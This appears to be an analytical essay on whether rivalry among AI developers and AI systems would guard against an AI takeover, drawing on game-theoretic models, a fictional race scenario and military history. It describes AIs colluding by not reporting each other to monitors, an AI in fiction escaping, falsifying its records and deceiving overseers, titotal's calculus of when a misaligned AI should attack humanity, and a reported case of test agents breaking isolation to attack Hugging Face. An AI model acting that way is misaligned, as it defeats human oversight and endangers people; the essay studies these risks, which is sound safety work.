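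Even a process that passed the threshold might soon stall. If two kinds of computation each took half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI could improve only one of them, eliminating that one entirely would at most double overall efficiency. AI research also needs experiments, so better ideas may not help much if there are too few chips to test them. By one estimate in the paper, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs.

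Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to tasks that computers can easily check, such as mathematics and writing efficient code. An AI could then become extraordinarily good at improving algorithms while getting better much more slowly at supply, diplomacy or field operations. Its lead would be large on the index but much smaller in a war, except perhaps in cyberattack, where a program can quickly check whether a break-in has worked.

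Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the acceleration has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He sees internal results that outsiders do not. He also has a commercial interest in people thinking Anthropic's models are powerful, although here he uses the claim to argue for slowing down.

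Public scores neither confirm nor refute his claim. The top score on Epoch's index rose from 156.2 in early February to 162.5 at the start of August, or about 13 points a year, which is close to the earlier trend. But that period includes little of the time he describes. Globaia's later figure of 174 would be a sharp jump, but it may come from a different edition of the index.

Amodei also says recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry. If the leading developers all speed up together, their lags in months may stay the same while the ratios between their capabilities widen. If only one sped up, it would also gain months on the others. Followers with little computing power would probably fall further behind in either case, because they could run fewer AI researchers and experiments.

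### Mergers, governments, theft and publication

A merger can create a large lead immediately, without anyone making a better model. Anthropic and OpenAI were about level at the start of August 2026. If they had merged then, their nearest rival would have been Moonshot, about four and a half months behind, and their nearest American rival would have been Google, nearly seven months behind. Judging by the estimates for the end of 2025, the merged company would also have used about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 11 per cent for OpenAI alone. The American companies merge in one of the two endings of AI 2027, in which the United States slows down to make its AI safe.

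Governments could go further. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over AI development worldwide. Such a project might absorb other developers at home and abroad. It would have to stay ahead of other countries, protect its models and research secrets from theft, and find a way to turn better AI into a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. They see some benefits in central control, such as common safeguards and less spread of dangerous models, but they also see a high risk of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control of AI.

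A national project would remove the domestic rivals that might have resisted a misaligned AI, and it could also provoke foreign rivals. Barnett and Scher describe a different scenario, in which countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Such threats would limit any lead, but only if governments could see what their rivals were building and interfere with it.

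A follower that steals the leader's model can match its capabilities in one step, although it still has only its own chips to run the model on. If the stolen model is misaligned, the follower now has a misaligned model too. Theft can therefore make developers look more evenly matched without adding an AI that would fight on humanity's side.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft, action against unauthorised distillation, and restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These measures would help American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones. They would also make AI development less evenly spread, removing some of the protection that rivals might provide against an AI takeover. Someone who fears a hostile AI more than a hostile government might judge this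 trade-off differently from Amodei.

Publication spreads the leader's methods more slowly than theft, but it lets followers build their own models. Wu expects rivals to repeat most breakthroughs soon, because researchers everywhere share the same scientific knowledge. This is less likely if the leading companies publish less, or if AI systems make the discoveries inside one company and no employee leaves with the knowledge.

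A limit on the pace of progress would restrict the growth rate itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as part of global talks. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes speed limits among its principles for legislation, to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for AI systems that can build their own successors entirely.

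If every leading developer obeyed such a limit, a three-month lag would produce ratios closer to the modest ones seen under steady growth. If the limit bound only the leader, followers would be able to catch up, including any that were less careful. A secret project that escaped the limit while everyone else obeyed it could gain a decisive lead.

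## Would AI systems from different developers fight each other or combine?

Rival AIs of similar strength could resist an attacker or join it. Misaligned AIs have reasons to distrust one another, but they share an interest in stopping people from shutting them down or changing their goals.

### titotal's model of an AI with rivals

titotal begins with an assumption that is common in the debate, without necessarily accepting it. Each misaligned AI has a single goal, which it pursues without limit and at any cost. An AI that wants to turn the world into paperclips cannot share it with one that wants pencils, so each would eventually have to destroy the other as well as humanity.

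Such an AI has to choose when to attack. Let *P*(*t*) be its chance of defeating humanity if it attacks after *t* years. This chance starts low, because a new AI has few resources and untested plans, and rises as the AI gains knowledge and power. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of AIs in the contest, including this one. If each AI is equally likely to win the final war among them, this AI's chance of beating both humanity and the other AIs is *P*/*N*. Waiting raises *P* but also raises *N*.

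titotal starts *P* at 1 per cent. In the first case below, *P* doubles every year until it reaches 100 per cent, while *N* grows by half each year. In the second case, the two growth rates change places.

| Years waited | *P* doubles, *N* grows by half: *P* | *N* | Chance of final victory | *P* grows by half, *N* doubles: *P* | *N* | Chance of final victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% |
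| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 4 | 0.56% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 16 | 0.32% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 14.8 | 6.8% | 14.8% | 100 | 0.15% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 25.6% | 256 | 0.10% |

In the first case, the best moment to attack is after about 6.6 years, when *P* reaches 100 per cent and the chance of final victory is almost 7 per cent. Each further year of delay cuts that chance by a third.

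In the second case, waiting never helps, so the AI does best to attack at once, even with only a 1 per cent chance of success. The same would be true if the starting chance were 10 per cent or 0.001 per cent. The AIs with the most reason to attack early are therefore the ones that improve slowly, and titotal expects a stream of doomed attacks if most AIs are like this.

An AI might also try to slow the arrival of rivals. In titotal's example, it arranges for another AI to cause a disaster bad enough to make people restrict new development. The slowdown comes in the third year, halves the first AI's *P*, and reduces the growth of *N* to 20 per cent a year. With the growth rates of the second case, the first AI's chance of final victory then peaks at about 2 per cent after 13 years, twice its chance from an immediate attack. If the slowdown comes in the sixth year, the later peak is only about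 0.4 per cent, so attacking at the start would have been better.

Competition also favours quick plans over reliable ones. Suppose a plan's chance of defeating humanity starts at the same 1 per cent but triples every year until it reaches a limit of 50 per cent, which takes about 3.6 years. If *N* grows by half each year, there are only about four AIs by then. The chance of final victory is about 12 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the slower plan that was certain to defeat humanity.

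An AI's rivals could also come from its own developer. Developers regularly replace a model with a new version, and titotal points out that the new version may have a different goal. Before the developer retired it, the old version would then have to attack, escape, or sabotage its successor. If new versions count, *N* could grow quickly even with a handful of developers. But a retired model that nobody is running would pose little competition, so counting every release would overstate *N*.

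titotal thinks that taking over the world is very hard and that early AGI will be weak, which would make the second case more realistic. titotal also says that this is probably a minority view among people who work on AI safety. If building an AGI took an enormous facility, *N* would grow slowly and the first case would be closer to the truth.

The model's main weakness is that it treats *P* and *N* as independent. In the formula, the other AIs matter only after humanity has lost. But they could defend people during the attack, which would lower *P*, or help the attacker, which would raise it.

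titotal considers both possibilities separately. If defeating humanity would also give the winner an advantage over the other AIs, they would all have a reason to stop whichever one came closest to succeeding. People could benefit by playing them off against one another, although the AIs would still unite against anything that threatened them all, such as shutting down the electricity grid. The opposite possibility is a coalition that shares knowledge and destroys any AI that refuses to join. titotal regards this as probably the worst outcome for people, but doubts that such a coalition would last.

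### Whether a coalition would hold together

titotal's reason for doubt is a game between two AIs that are both preparing to defeat humanity. Each can attack the other now or wait and grow stronger. The numbers are points that roughly represent each one's percentage chance of winning in the end.

| | AI B attacks | AI B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **AI A attacks** | A gets 20, B gets 20 | A gets 51, B gets 10 |
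| **AI A waits** | A gets 10, B gets 51 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. Attacking is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They therefore attack each other and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

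The result depends on a very small advantage from striking first. Suppose an AI that attacks while the other waits gets 45 instead of 51. If B waits, A now does better by waiting too, so neither has a reason to break the truce. Mutual attack is still stable, because if one AI attacks, the other gets 20 by attacking and only 10 by waiting. The outcome therefore depends on what each AI expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will wait.

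Nobody knows how much AIs would actually gain or lose by fighting each other. An AI would gain a lot from striking first if it could seize all the computers the other AI ran on. It would gain less if the other AI had copies in many places that could retaliate. Fighting could also alert people to both AIs, a further disadvantage for any AI that still needed to hide.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that as more people obtain AIs that obey their owners, the owners will face a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. It assumes that striking first gives a large advantage, so the first owner to attack would probably win.

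A successful attack on rival AI systems is more plausible when there is one rival than when there are many. An attacker with 19 rivals has to disable all of them or face the survivors. If each strike had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 19 worked would be only about 14 per cent. But the strikes would not be independent if the rivals ran on similar hardware and software, because exploiting one flaw might disable most of them.

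Human groups often solve such dilemmas by giving a third party the power to punish whoever breaks an agreement. titotal argues that only another AGI could fill that role for AGIs, and that it would want the other two dead. AIs that grow at different speeds would also find it hard to keep the peace, because the slower one would have a reason to attack before it fell too far behind.

Yet an alliance would need to last only until people had lost. The United States and the Soviet Union stayed allied until they had defeated Germany, and became enemies soon afterwards. titotal's argument is reassuring only if the AIs would betray one another early enough to ruin the attack. AIs that need each other's help against humanity have a reason to put off any betrayal until they have won.

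The AIs might also avoid fighting by agreeing on a compromise. An AI that wants red paperclips and an AI that wants blue ones could agree to make 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, in proportion to their strength. Both would avoid the damage of a war. But such a deal faces a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot be trusted to keep it later. If the first AI became much stronger, it could stop making blue paperclips.

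It would be hard to learn a current model's goals by inspecting its program, which is how some people expect AIs to decide whether to trust each other. Those goals, if the model has any, depend on billions of learned numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. More advanced AIs may be better at interpreting these numbers, but they may also be better at hiding their intentions.

### Would separately trained AIs act as one?

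Barnett thinks it unlikely that any unified AI, or unified group of AIs, could take over while people are still in charge. He argues that wealth among people, revenue among businesses and power among countries are all very unequal, but a single person, business or country rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He would expect the same of power among AIs without strong evidence that AI is different.

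This is better evidence against a single dominant AI than against a coalition. AIs running in the data centres of the five largest chip owners could together control far more computing power than any one of them alone.

Barnett replies that a coalition would not form automatically. Competing companies train their AIs separately, and even AIs from the same training run can differ after developers adjust them for different uses. Identical copies might not cooperate either, because each could care about its own fate. If each copy wants resources for itself, the copies are competitors even though they have the same kind of goal.

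Barnett adds that coordination takes work, because large groups have to exchange information and avoid duplicating or undoing one another's efforts. Being better at game theory does not remove this work. Present AIs cannot merge into one agent, and Barnett expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, so people would see power becoming concentrated and could respond before the danger grew too great. He thinks people would already have handed over control for other reasons by the time AIs could coordinate almost perfectly.

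People might not notice AIs gradually getting better at working together against them, because the AIs would have a reason to hide it and could practise on ordinary shared tasks that looked harmless. A coalition could also succeed without perfect coordination, as armies can even when soldiers disagree, misunderstand orders and sometimes desert.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky answers the balance-of-power objection by arguing that the number of companies and governments with AI makes little difference if AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. In that case, he argues, the total number and resources of the AIs matter, compared with those of people. This follows from his assumptions, but Barnett disputes the assumption that the AIs would be on the same side.

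In the 2025 discussion of Kokotajlo's response to Buterin, AI safety researcher Lukas Finnveden argues that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be both motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. He doesn't expect them to rely on promises, since they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, for example by controlling something the others needed. Finnveden says he would consider a joint takeover meaningfully less likely if someone showed that such arrangements were very difficult.

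In the same discussion, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argues that similar methods and data might produce similar AIs even with hundreds or thousands of leading companies. He notes that a model can already come to behave like another model whose output is in its training data.

Similar AIs could all be misaligned without being allies. Two AIs that both learned to seek power might each want it for themselves. Similar training would make them allies only if it gave them the same aim for the world, or made each better at predicting and trusting the other.

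The AIs' aims might also converge. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AGI might change its own goals in order to bargain, make promises and resist blackmail more effectively. This would work only if other agents could at least partly observe those goals. In a very competitive environment, AGIs might end up with nearly the same goals, chosen for their effect on others. The argument is theoretical and assumes that AIs can reliably rewrite their own goals. If it is right, the variety that Barnett expects from separate training runs might not last.

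*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could conspire without discussing it, because each would recognise the situation they were in. An AI assigned to check another's work might choose not to report a suspicious change, hoping that other AIs would do the same for it. Blocking messages between AIs would not prevent this. But without communicating, AIs could cooperate by doing nothing much more easily than they could carry out a complicated attack, which would require them to coordinate their timing and divide up the work.

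Most of these replies assume that all the leading AIs are misaligned. If several were aligned, they would already share the goal of protecting people, while the misaligned ones might have nothing in common except their opponents. The AIs would then be more likely to split into two camps than to unite against humanity. The strength of each camp would depend on which AIs had the most computing power and which people trusted.

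### When would a misaligned AI expose the others?

Even a misaligned AI might help people if it expected to gain more from them than from a takeover. Davidson asked in the 2025 discussion why misaligned AIs would make deals only with one another. If even one faction sided with people, it could inform on the others.

titotal mentions two other motives. An AI that planned to win people's trust could gain it by exposing a competitor. An AI whose goal required living people, however badly it meant to treat them, would have to stop another AI from killing them.

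A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might do better by using humanity's resources to defeat the other two, in return for 80 per cent of everything humanity could later reach in space, than by joining them and splitting it three ways. If the three together have a 60 per cent chance of defeating humanity, an equal split is worth 20 per cent to each. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would then do better with the 80 per cent offer if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that humanity will hand over the promised share.

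A larger coalition can be broken up with a smaller offer. With ten AIs and the same chance of success, an equal split is worth 6 per cent to each, so an offer of 10 per cent would be better if the chance of its being honoured were above 60 per cent. A larger coalition also has more possible informers. If each of 20 members had an independent 5 per cent chance of informing, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. AIs with similar training might make the same choice, which would lower that figure. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the others win despite the warning and punish the informer.

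Finnveden supports offering deals but doubts people would credibly promise AIs a large share of all future resources. Davidson replied that a large share might not be necessary, because some AIs may value extra resources much less once they have a certain amount. An AI that wanted only enough computers to keep running, for example, would gain little from conquering a galaxy. He added that a few people could make a worthwhile offer without everyone else's agreement. People could also back their promises with established legal institutions, whereas AIs planning a takeover would be asking for trust while deceiving others and breaking the law. Others in the discussion thought people could not enforce any deal with a superintelligence.

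*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a paper that deliberately overstates its case to provoke disagreement, proposes paying AIs that cooperated when they could have helped a takeover. The AIs would be paid after the singularity, the period of extremely rapid change that the paper expects AI to bring about. The paper argues that by then, checking which AIs had really cooperated and rewarding them generously would take very few resources. An AI that expects its developer to retire or retrain it within months would have to believe that someone would still keep track of what it was owed.

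People would also have to know which AI to believe, since a guilty AI could accuse an innocent one. Finnveden expects people to be unable to judge such disputes once AIs are capable enough. Davidson is more hopeful about simple evidence, such as proof that an AI tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers, or knew the answer to a research question and withheld it. An AI that anticipated this could avoid plans that left such evidence, but it would then have fewer options.

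An AI that truthfully reports a hostile coalition of AIs could still become dangerous later. If people rewarded it with computing power and control over its defeated rivals, they might break up the coalition but make one hostile AI much stronger.

### A fictional race with one-month gaps

The scenario that AI Futures Project published in early 2026 combines many of these possibilities. It is fiction, so it is not evidence that AIs would behave this way, but it is useful because it has to fill in steps that general arguments leave out.

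In the story, the American company OpenBrain leads two domestic rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, by one month. The Chinese company DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals an OpenBrain model. OpenBrain's misaligned model Agent-4 then escapes to DeepCent and merges with the misaligned model there, later called Deep-2. The two run as one organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies. They still need each other because neither can seize power alone.

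Elaris's model, Elara-3, is aligned. After a leak about Agent-4, the American government has the two models test each other. Elara-3 finds that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts cannot reach a clear verdict. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

By then Agent-4 has copied itself elsewhere. It publishes its parameters online and offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen begin to use it, and some give it control of weapons. The spread of AI among countries helps the attacker here, because governments that want independence from the United States give Agent-4 more places to run.

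Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and much of that chance depends on turning people against one another. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, because the United States has more computers. When the United States responds with restraint to a drone attack on a data centre, Agent-4 and Deep-2 give up on provoking a world war and contact Elara-3 to negotiate.

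The three AIs agree to divide everything beyond Earth. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 manages the other 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Together they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Consensus-1 needs special chips that take almost a year to produce, so for the first few months governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, while the other governments hear only about a treaty to limit AI.

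The settlement is surprisingly generous to the weaker side. If the 10 per cent estimate is right, people and Elara-3 would probably win a war, yet they give up three quarters of space. In the scenario, they accept this because they fear the destruction a war would cause and because Elara-3 prefers a safe share to a gamble. Kokotajlo, who helped select the events, comments that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have followed. The author chose the ending in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to work out.

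The author lists two advantages of aligned AIs. They are telling the truth, which is easier to keep consistent than a lie, and they can get help from people once people know whom to trust. In the story, the American government helps by forcing OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, which lets Elara-3 recover from a technical disadvantage.

Misaligned AIs also have two advantages. They can do harm in whichever area is hardest to defend, and they can act without asking permission or obeying the law. Agent-4, for instance, helps criminals and then offers to help governments fight crime. Both advantages take effect quickly, whereas moving computing power to a trusted AI takes time. The author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have succeeded if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them.

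More companies at the frontier would also produce a wider variety of AIs. The author thinks this makes it more likely both that someone builds an aligned AI and that someone builds a misaligned one, and is unsure which effect would matter more. A close race also leaves less time for safety work. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes how this encourages developers who expect a single winner to give up as much safety as they must to stay ahead and hope that enough remains. Close competition could therefore make it less likely that any of the competing AIs is aligned, which would weaken the protection that competition is supposed to provide.

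### What AI agents have done so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated anyway.

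The incident weakens the claim that large numbers of AI agents cannot yet work together without people organising them. It is weak evidence about whether AI systems from different developers would cooperate, because all the agents came from OpenAI. METR also thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored, which is very different from planning a takeover. About 500 agents did not take part, so having the same developer did not lead every agent to join. It is unclear from that number alone whether they objected, were busy with something else or never had the chance.

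*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats collusion between AI agents as a distinct danger alongside conflict. Models that cooperate on an ordinary task may only be doing what their users want, so the disagreement between Barnett and his critics needs a more specific test.

An experiment could give models from different developers a shared task in which they would score higher by jointly misleading the person supervising them. Researchers could compare these mixed groups with groups of models from a single developer. If the mixed groups colluded much less often, that would support Barnett's view. If they colluded just as often, separate training would offer little protection, at least among present models. Researchers could also test Davidson's suggestion by rewarding any model that reported the others, and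 vary the reward to see how large it must be to stop a group from colluding.

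## What does the history of war say about a stronger attacker?

An AI that attacked people, alone or with other AIs, would have to defeat human armed forces and then stay in control. Human attackers with large advantages have often failed at one or the other. Weisiger draws on this history to argue that the first state with AGI would gain a military advantage, but a smaller and less certain one than many people expect. He considers two ways an AGI could outperform human commanders, by making better decisions and by making them faster.

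### What better decisions can gain

Cleverness helps less in war than in many other activities, because the enemy tries to be unpredictable. Suppose an army can attack through either of two mountain passes, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. An attacker who notices that the defender always guards the northern pass can win by taking the southern one, but a defender who chooses by coin toss will block half of all attacks, however intelligent the attacker is. Game theorists call this random choice a mixed strategy. Weisiger concludes that even a perfectly intelligent attacker would lose a significant share of the time, and would still take losses when it won.

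The coin toss stops working if the attacker can see where the defender's troops are going, or has enough troops to attack both passes at once. Unpredictability therefore helps most when the defender can keep secrets and the two sides are fairly evenly matched.

Germany's conquest of France in 1940 is Weisiger's main example. The Germans deceived the Allies into expecting the main attack in the Low Countries, then sent their strongest forces through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. Even an AGI could not have removed that risk. The case is also a warning to defenders, because the gamble worked, and France lost in six weeks despite having one of the strongest armies in the world.

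Weisiger expects a military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, especially when the system is new. Present AI systems solve hard problems but also make basic reasoning errors.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, describes a similar worry from the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down enemy missiles automatically. He argued that the programmers would have to guess what enemy weapons were like, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it had to work. Other military software became reliable only because programmers repaired it in the field, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

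An AI planning a takeover would have the same difficulty, since it could rehearse parts of the plan but not the whole. However, it might repair its own software much faster than Parnas's programmers could repair theirs, so his objection is stronger against a plan that must succeed within hours than against a slow campaign.

Weisiger thinks cyberattack is the area where an AGI would be most likely to outdo people. But he notes that past cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had every reason to use its full abilities against Ukraine. This evidence is weaker than his evidence about land war, because it shows what human hackers have achieved, and AI models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

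### Speed, countermeasures and resupply

Modern firepower can destroy almost any force that gathers in one place. Defenders therefore spread out, hide, combine different kinds of weapons and give up ground to gain time. An AGI with very accurate simulations could find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects even that route to involve substantial losses.

Greater speed might overcome these defences, for example if an AGI directed swarms of drones faster than people could respond. Weisiger replies that enemies develop countermeasures to every innovation. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with targeted jamming and simple netting. The more useful a weapon is, the harder the enemy tries to destroy it, so an army that relied on AGI would constantly need new equipment.

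Factory output would then limit how fast the attacker could advance. An attacker that started with 100,000 drones, lost 10,000 a day and built 4,000 a day would run out in about 17 days. After that it could use only 4,000 a day, however well it planned.

Weisiger expects AGI to widen the gap between modern armies and those unprepared for modern war. AGI would give less of an advantage against an advanced army that lacked it, partly because less capable AI already provides much of the same speed. Well-supplied defenders who used advanced AI would become even harder to attack.

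But the two countries fighting in Ukraine have similar science and industry, and each can understand and copy the other's weapons. *War Is from Mars* argues that machine guns would devastate soldiers with spears, but that an economy that can produce machine guns seldom sends out soldiers with spears. It calls the Spanish conquest of Mexico and the Battle of Omdurman "exceptional outliers". At Omdurman, in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost fewer than 50 of its own soldiers.

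In both cases, the two sides had developed their weapons largely apart, but AIs and people would share one economy until the fighting began. A gap as wide as the one at Omdurman would therefore require either very fast progress or a long period in which the attacker hid what it could do.

### Nuclear weapons and the American monopoly

Weisiger thinks AGI would not protect a country against an enemy's nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Even if a surprise attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. A single warhead could destroy a city, so he thinks no rational government would try such an attack. He expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring direct challenges to the core interests of the states that have them. Whether the same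 threat would deter an AI is a separate question.

The United States faced no such threat from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. This was one of the largest military leads in modern history, yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

The lead was less useful than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army was large enough to threaten Western Europe. In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill up to 2.7 million people. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or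 to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

Restraint also played a part, since Americans had just finished a world war and the idea of starting an atomic one horrified many of their leaders. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the Harmon committee's findings suggest that a less scrupulous government would also have failed to dominate the Soviet Union by 1949.

That might have changed if the monopoly had lasted longer. By 1953, the United States had more than a thousand bombs and had tested a hydrogen weapon. But it had lost the monopoly before it could build enough weapons to exploit it, partly because Soviet spies had stolen the design of the plutonium bomb. The case supports Davidson's view that a short lead gives little advantage when preparing an attack takes years of construction. It is less reassuring about an attack that depends on software, because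 an AI can copy itself much faster than a country can produce plutonium.

Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. So he doubts that even a reliable monopoly would let a country win ordinary disputes, and he expects that the obstacles to dominating everyone would remain.

### How often the stronger side wins

Weisiger thinks AGI might make it even harder to turn a battlefield victory into political control, something the United States failed to do in Afghanistan and Iraq. He argues that no message, however well written, can persuade people to act against their core interests, and that people who suspected a message was AGI propaganda might resist more fiercely.

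The political scientist Ivan Arreguin-Toft ran a broader test in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studying 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger. He counted a conflict as a war if it caused 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. The stronger side's figure had to be at least ten times the weaker side's, which left it at least five times as large after he halved it to allow for commitments elsewhere.

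The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of these wars, but its advantage shrank over time:

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

To qualify as the stronger side, a country needs only a little over three times its opponent's population and three times as many soldiers, because the measure multiplies the two numbers. The measure also leaves out the quality of weapons, which Arreguin-Toft treats as multiplying or dividing a side's strength. The results are therefore little evidence about how an attacker would fare with a thousand times its opponent's strength, or with weapons a generation ahead.

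A "win" can also be temporary. The table leaves out the wars in Afghanistan (2002) and Iraq (2003), but the overall figure includes them, and it comes to 71.5 per cent only if both count as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021. Both wars fit Weisiger's distinction between winning on the battlefield and getting the political result one wanted, and they suggest that the table may overstate how often the stronger side got that result.

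Other features of the data may make attackers look weaker than they are. A country that surrendered at once would not appear, because too few people would have died. Arreguin-Toft also excluded a few wars in which the two sides became much more equal during the fighting. A small attacker that grew quickly by gaining allies could therefore be missing from the list.

He thinks weaker sides have won mainly because the two sides' strategies were mismatched. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, aims to destroy its will to fight. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time. When they used different kinds, the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time. Wars with mismatched strategies also lasted longer, which gave the stronger side's public and politicians time to tire of them.

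An AI attacker might begin as the weaker side, with few weapons and no territory. Weaker sides have done well in recent wars, but their victories are poor precedents for a takeover. North Vietnam outlasted the United States without ever having to conquer it. A similar strategy might help an AI that wanted only to survive in hidden computers, but an AI that wanted to rule the world could not wait for its opponent to withdraw, because humanity has nowhere else to go.

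### Do others unite against the strongest?

A strong attacker would have a much harder time if everyone else combined against it. According to one of the best-known theories in international relations, when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others build up their own forces or form alliances to stop it, so power tends to stay balanced.

Most of the evidence for this theory came from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies of other places and earlier times, including Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BCE, Persia and the Greek cities, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900.

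Kaufman and colleagues say that one state has hegemony over another when it effectively controls the other's foreign policy. They call a system hierarchical when one state dominates most of it by political and military means. They count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might dominate the system, so a state that joins the strongest power to fight a local rival is not balancing.

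Hegemony was repeatedly the outcome. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), a journal article from the same project, also found no general tendency towards balance. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that they gave strong reasons to doubt that balance is the normal condition.

Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons why resistance can fail. Distant states leave the fighting to those nearest the threat, which may submit because they expect to be destroyed if they fight. States may disagree about which rival is the most dangerous, and the strongest state can offer some of them a share of its gains. Copying the strongest state's methods can also threaten powerful people inside a state, who then block the reforms.

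Most of these problems could arise in a conflict with an AI. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 exploits some of them by offering help to governments that fear the United States. The findings weaken the premise that the rest of the world would oppose an attacker, because they show that a shared danger does not always unite its potential victims.

The findings do not suggest that domination is quick or complete. Assyria built its empire over about two centuries, and Rome never conquered the Parthian Empire or all the German tribes. Governments can now warn each other in seconds, while a warning in the ancient world might have taken weeks to arrive. But Europe's balance lasted partly because new powers joined from its edges, notably Russia and the United States. In a contest for the whole world, no outside country would be left to join.

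### Small forces that conquered empires

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts) uses three cases from the early 1500s to argue that an attacker can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, but then lost control of the capital, Tenochtitlán, and fought his way out with heavy losses. When he returned in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. By then, smallpox had killed many people on all sides.

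Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and just as a civil war was ending. The emperor let him approach because he promised peace, and Pizarro ambushed him. Pizarro then ruled through the emperor and later through other local leaders. The Spanish did not control the whole empire until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. His enemies had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did.

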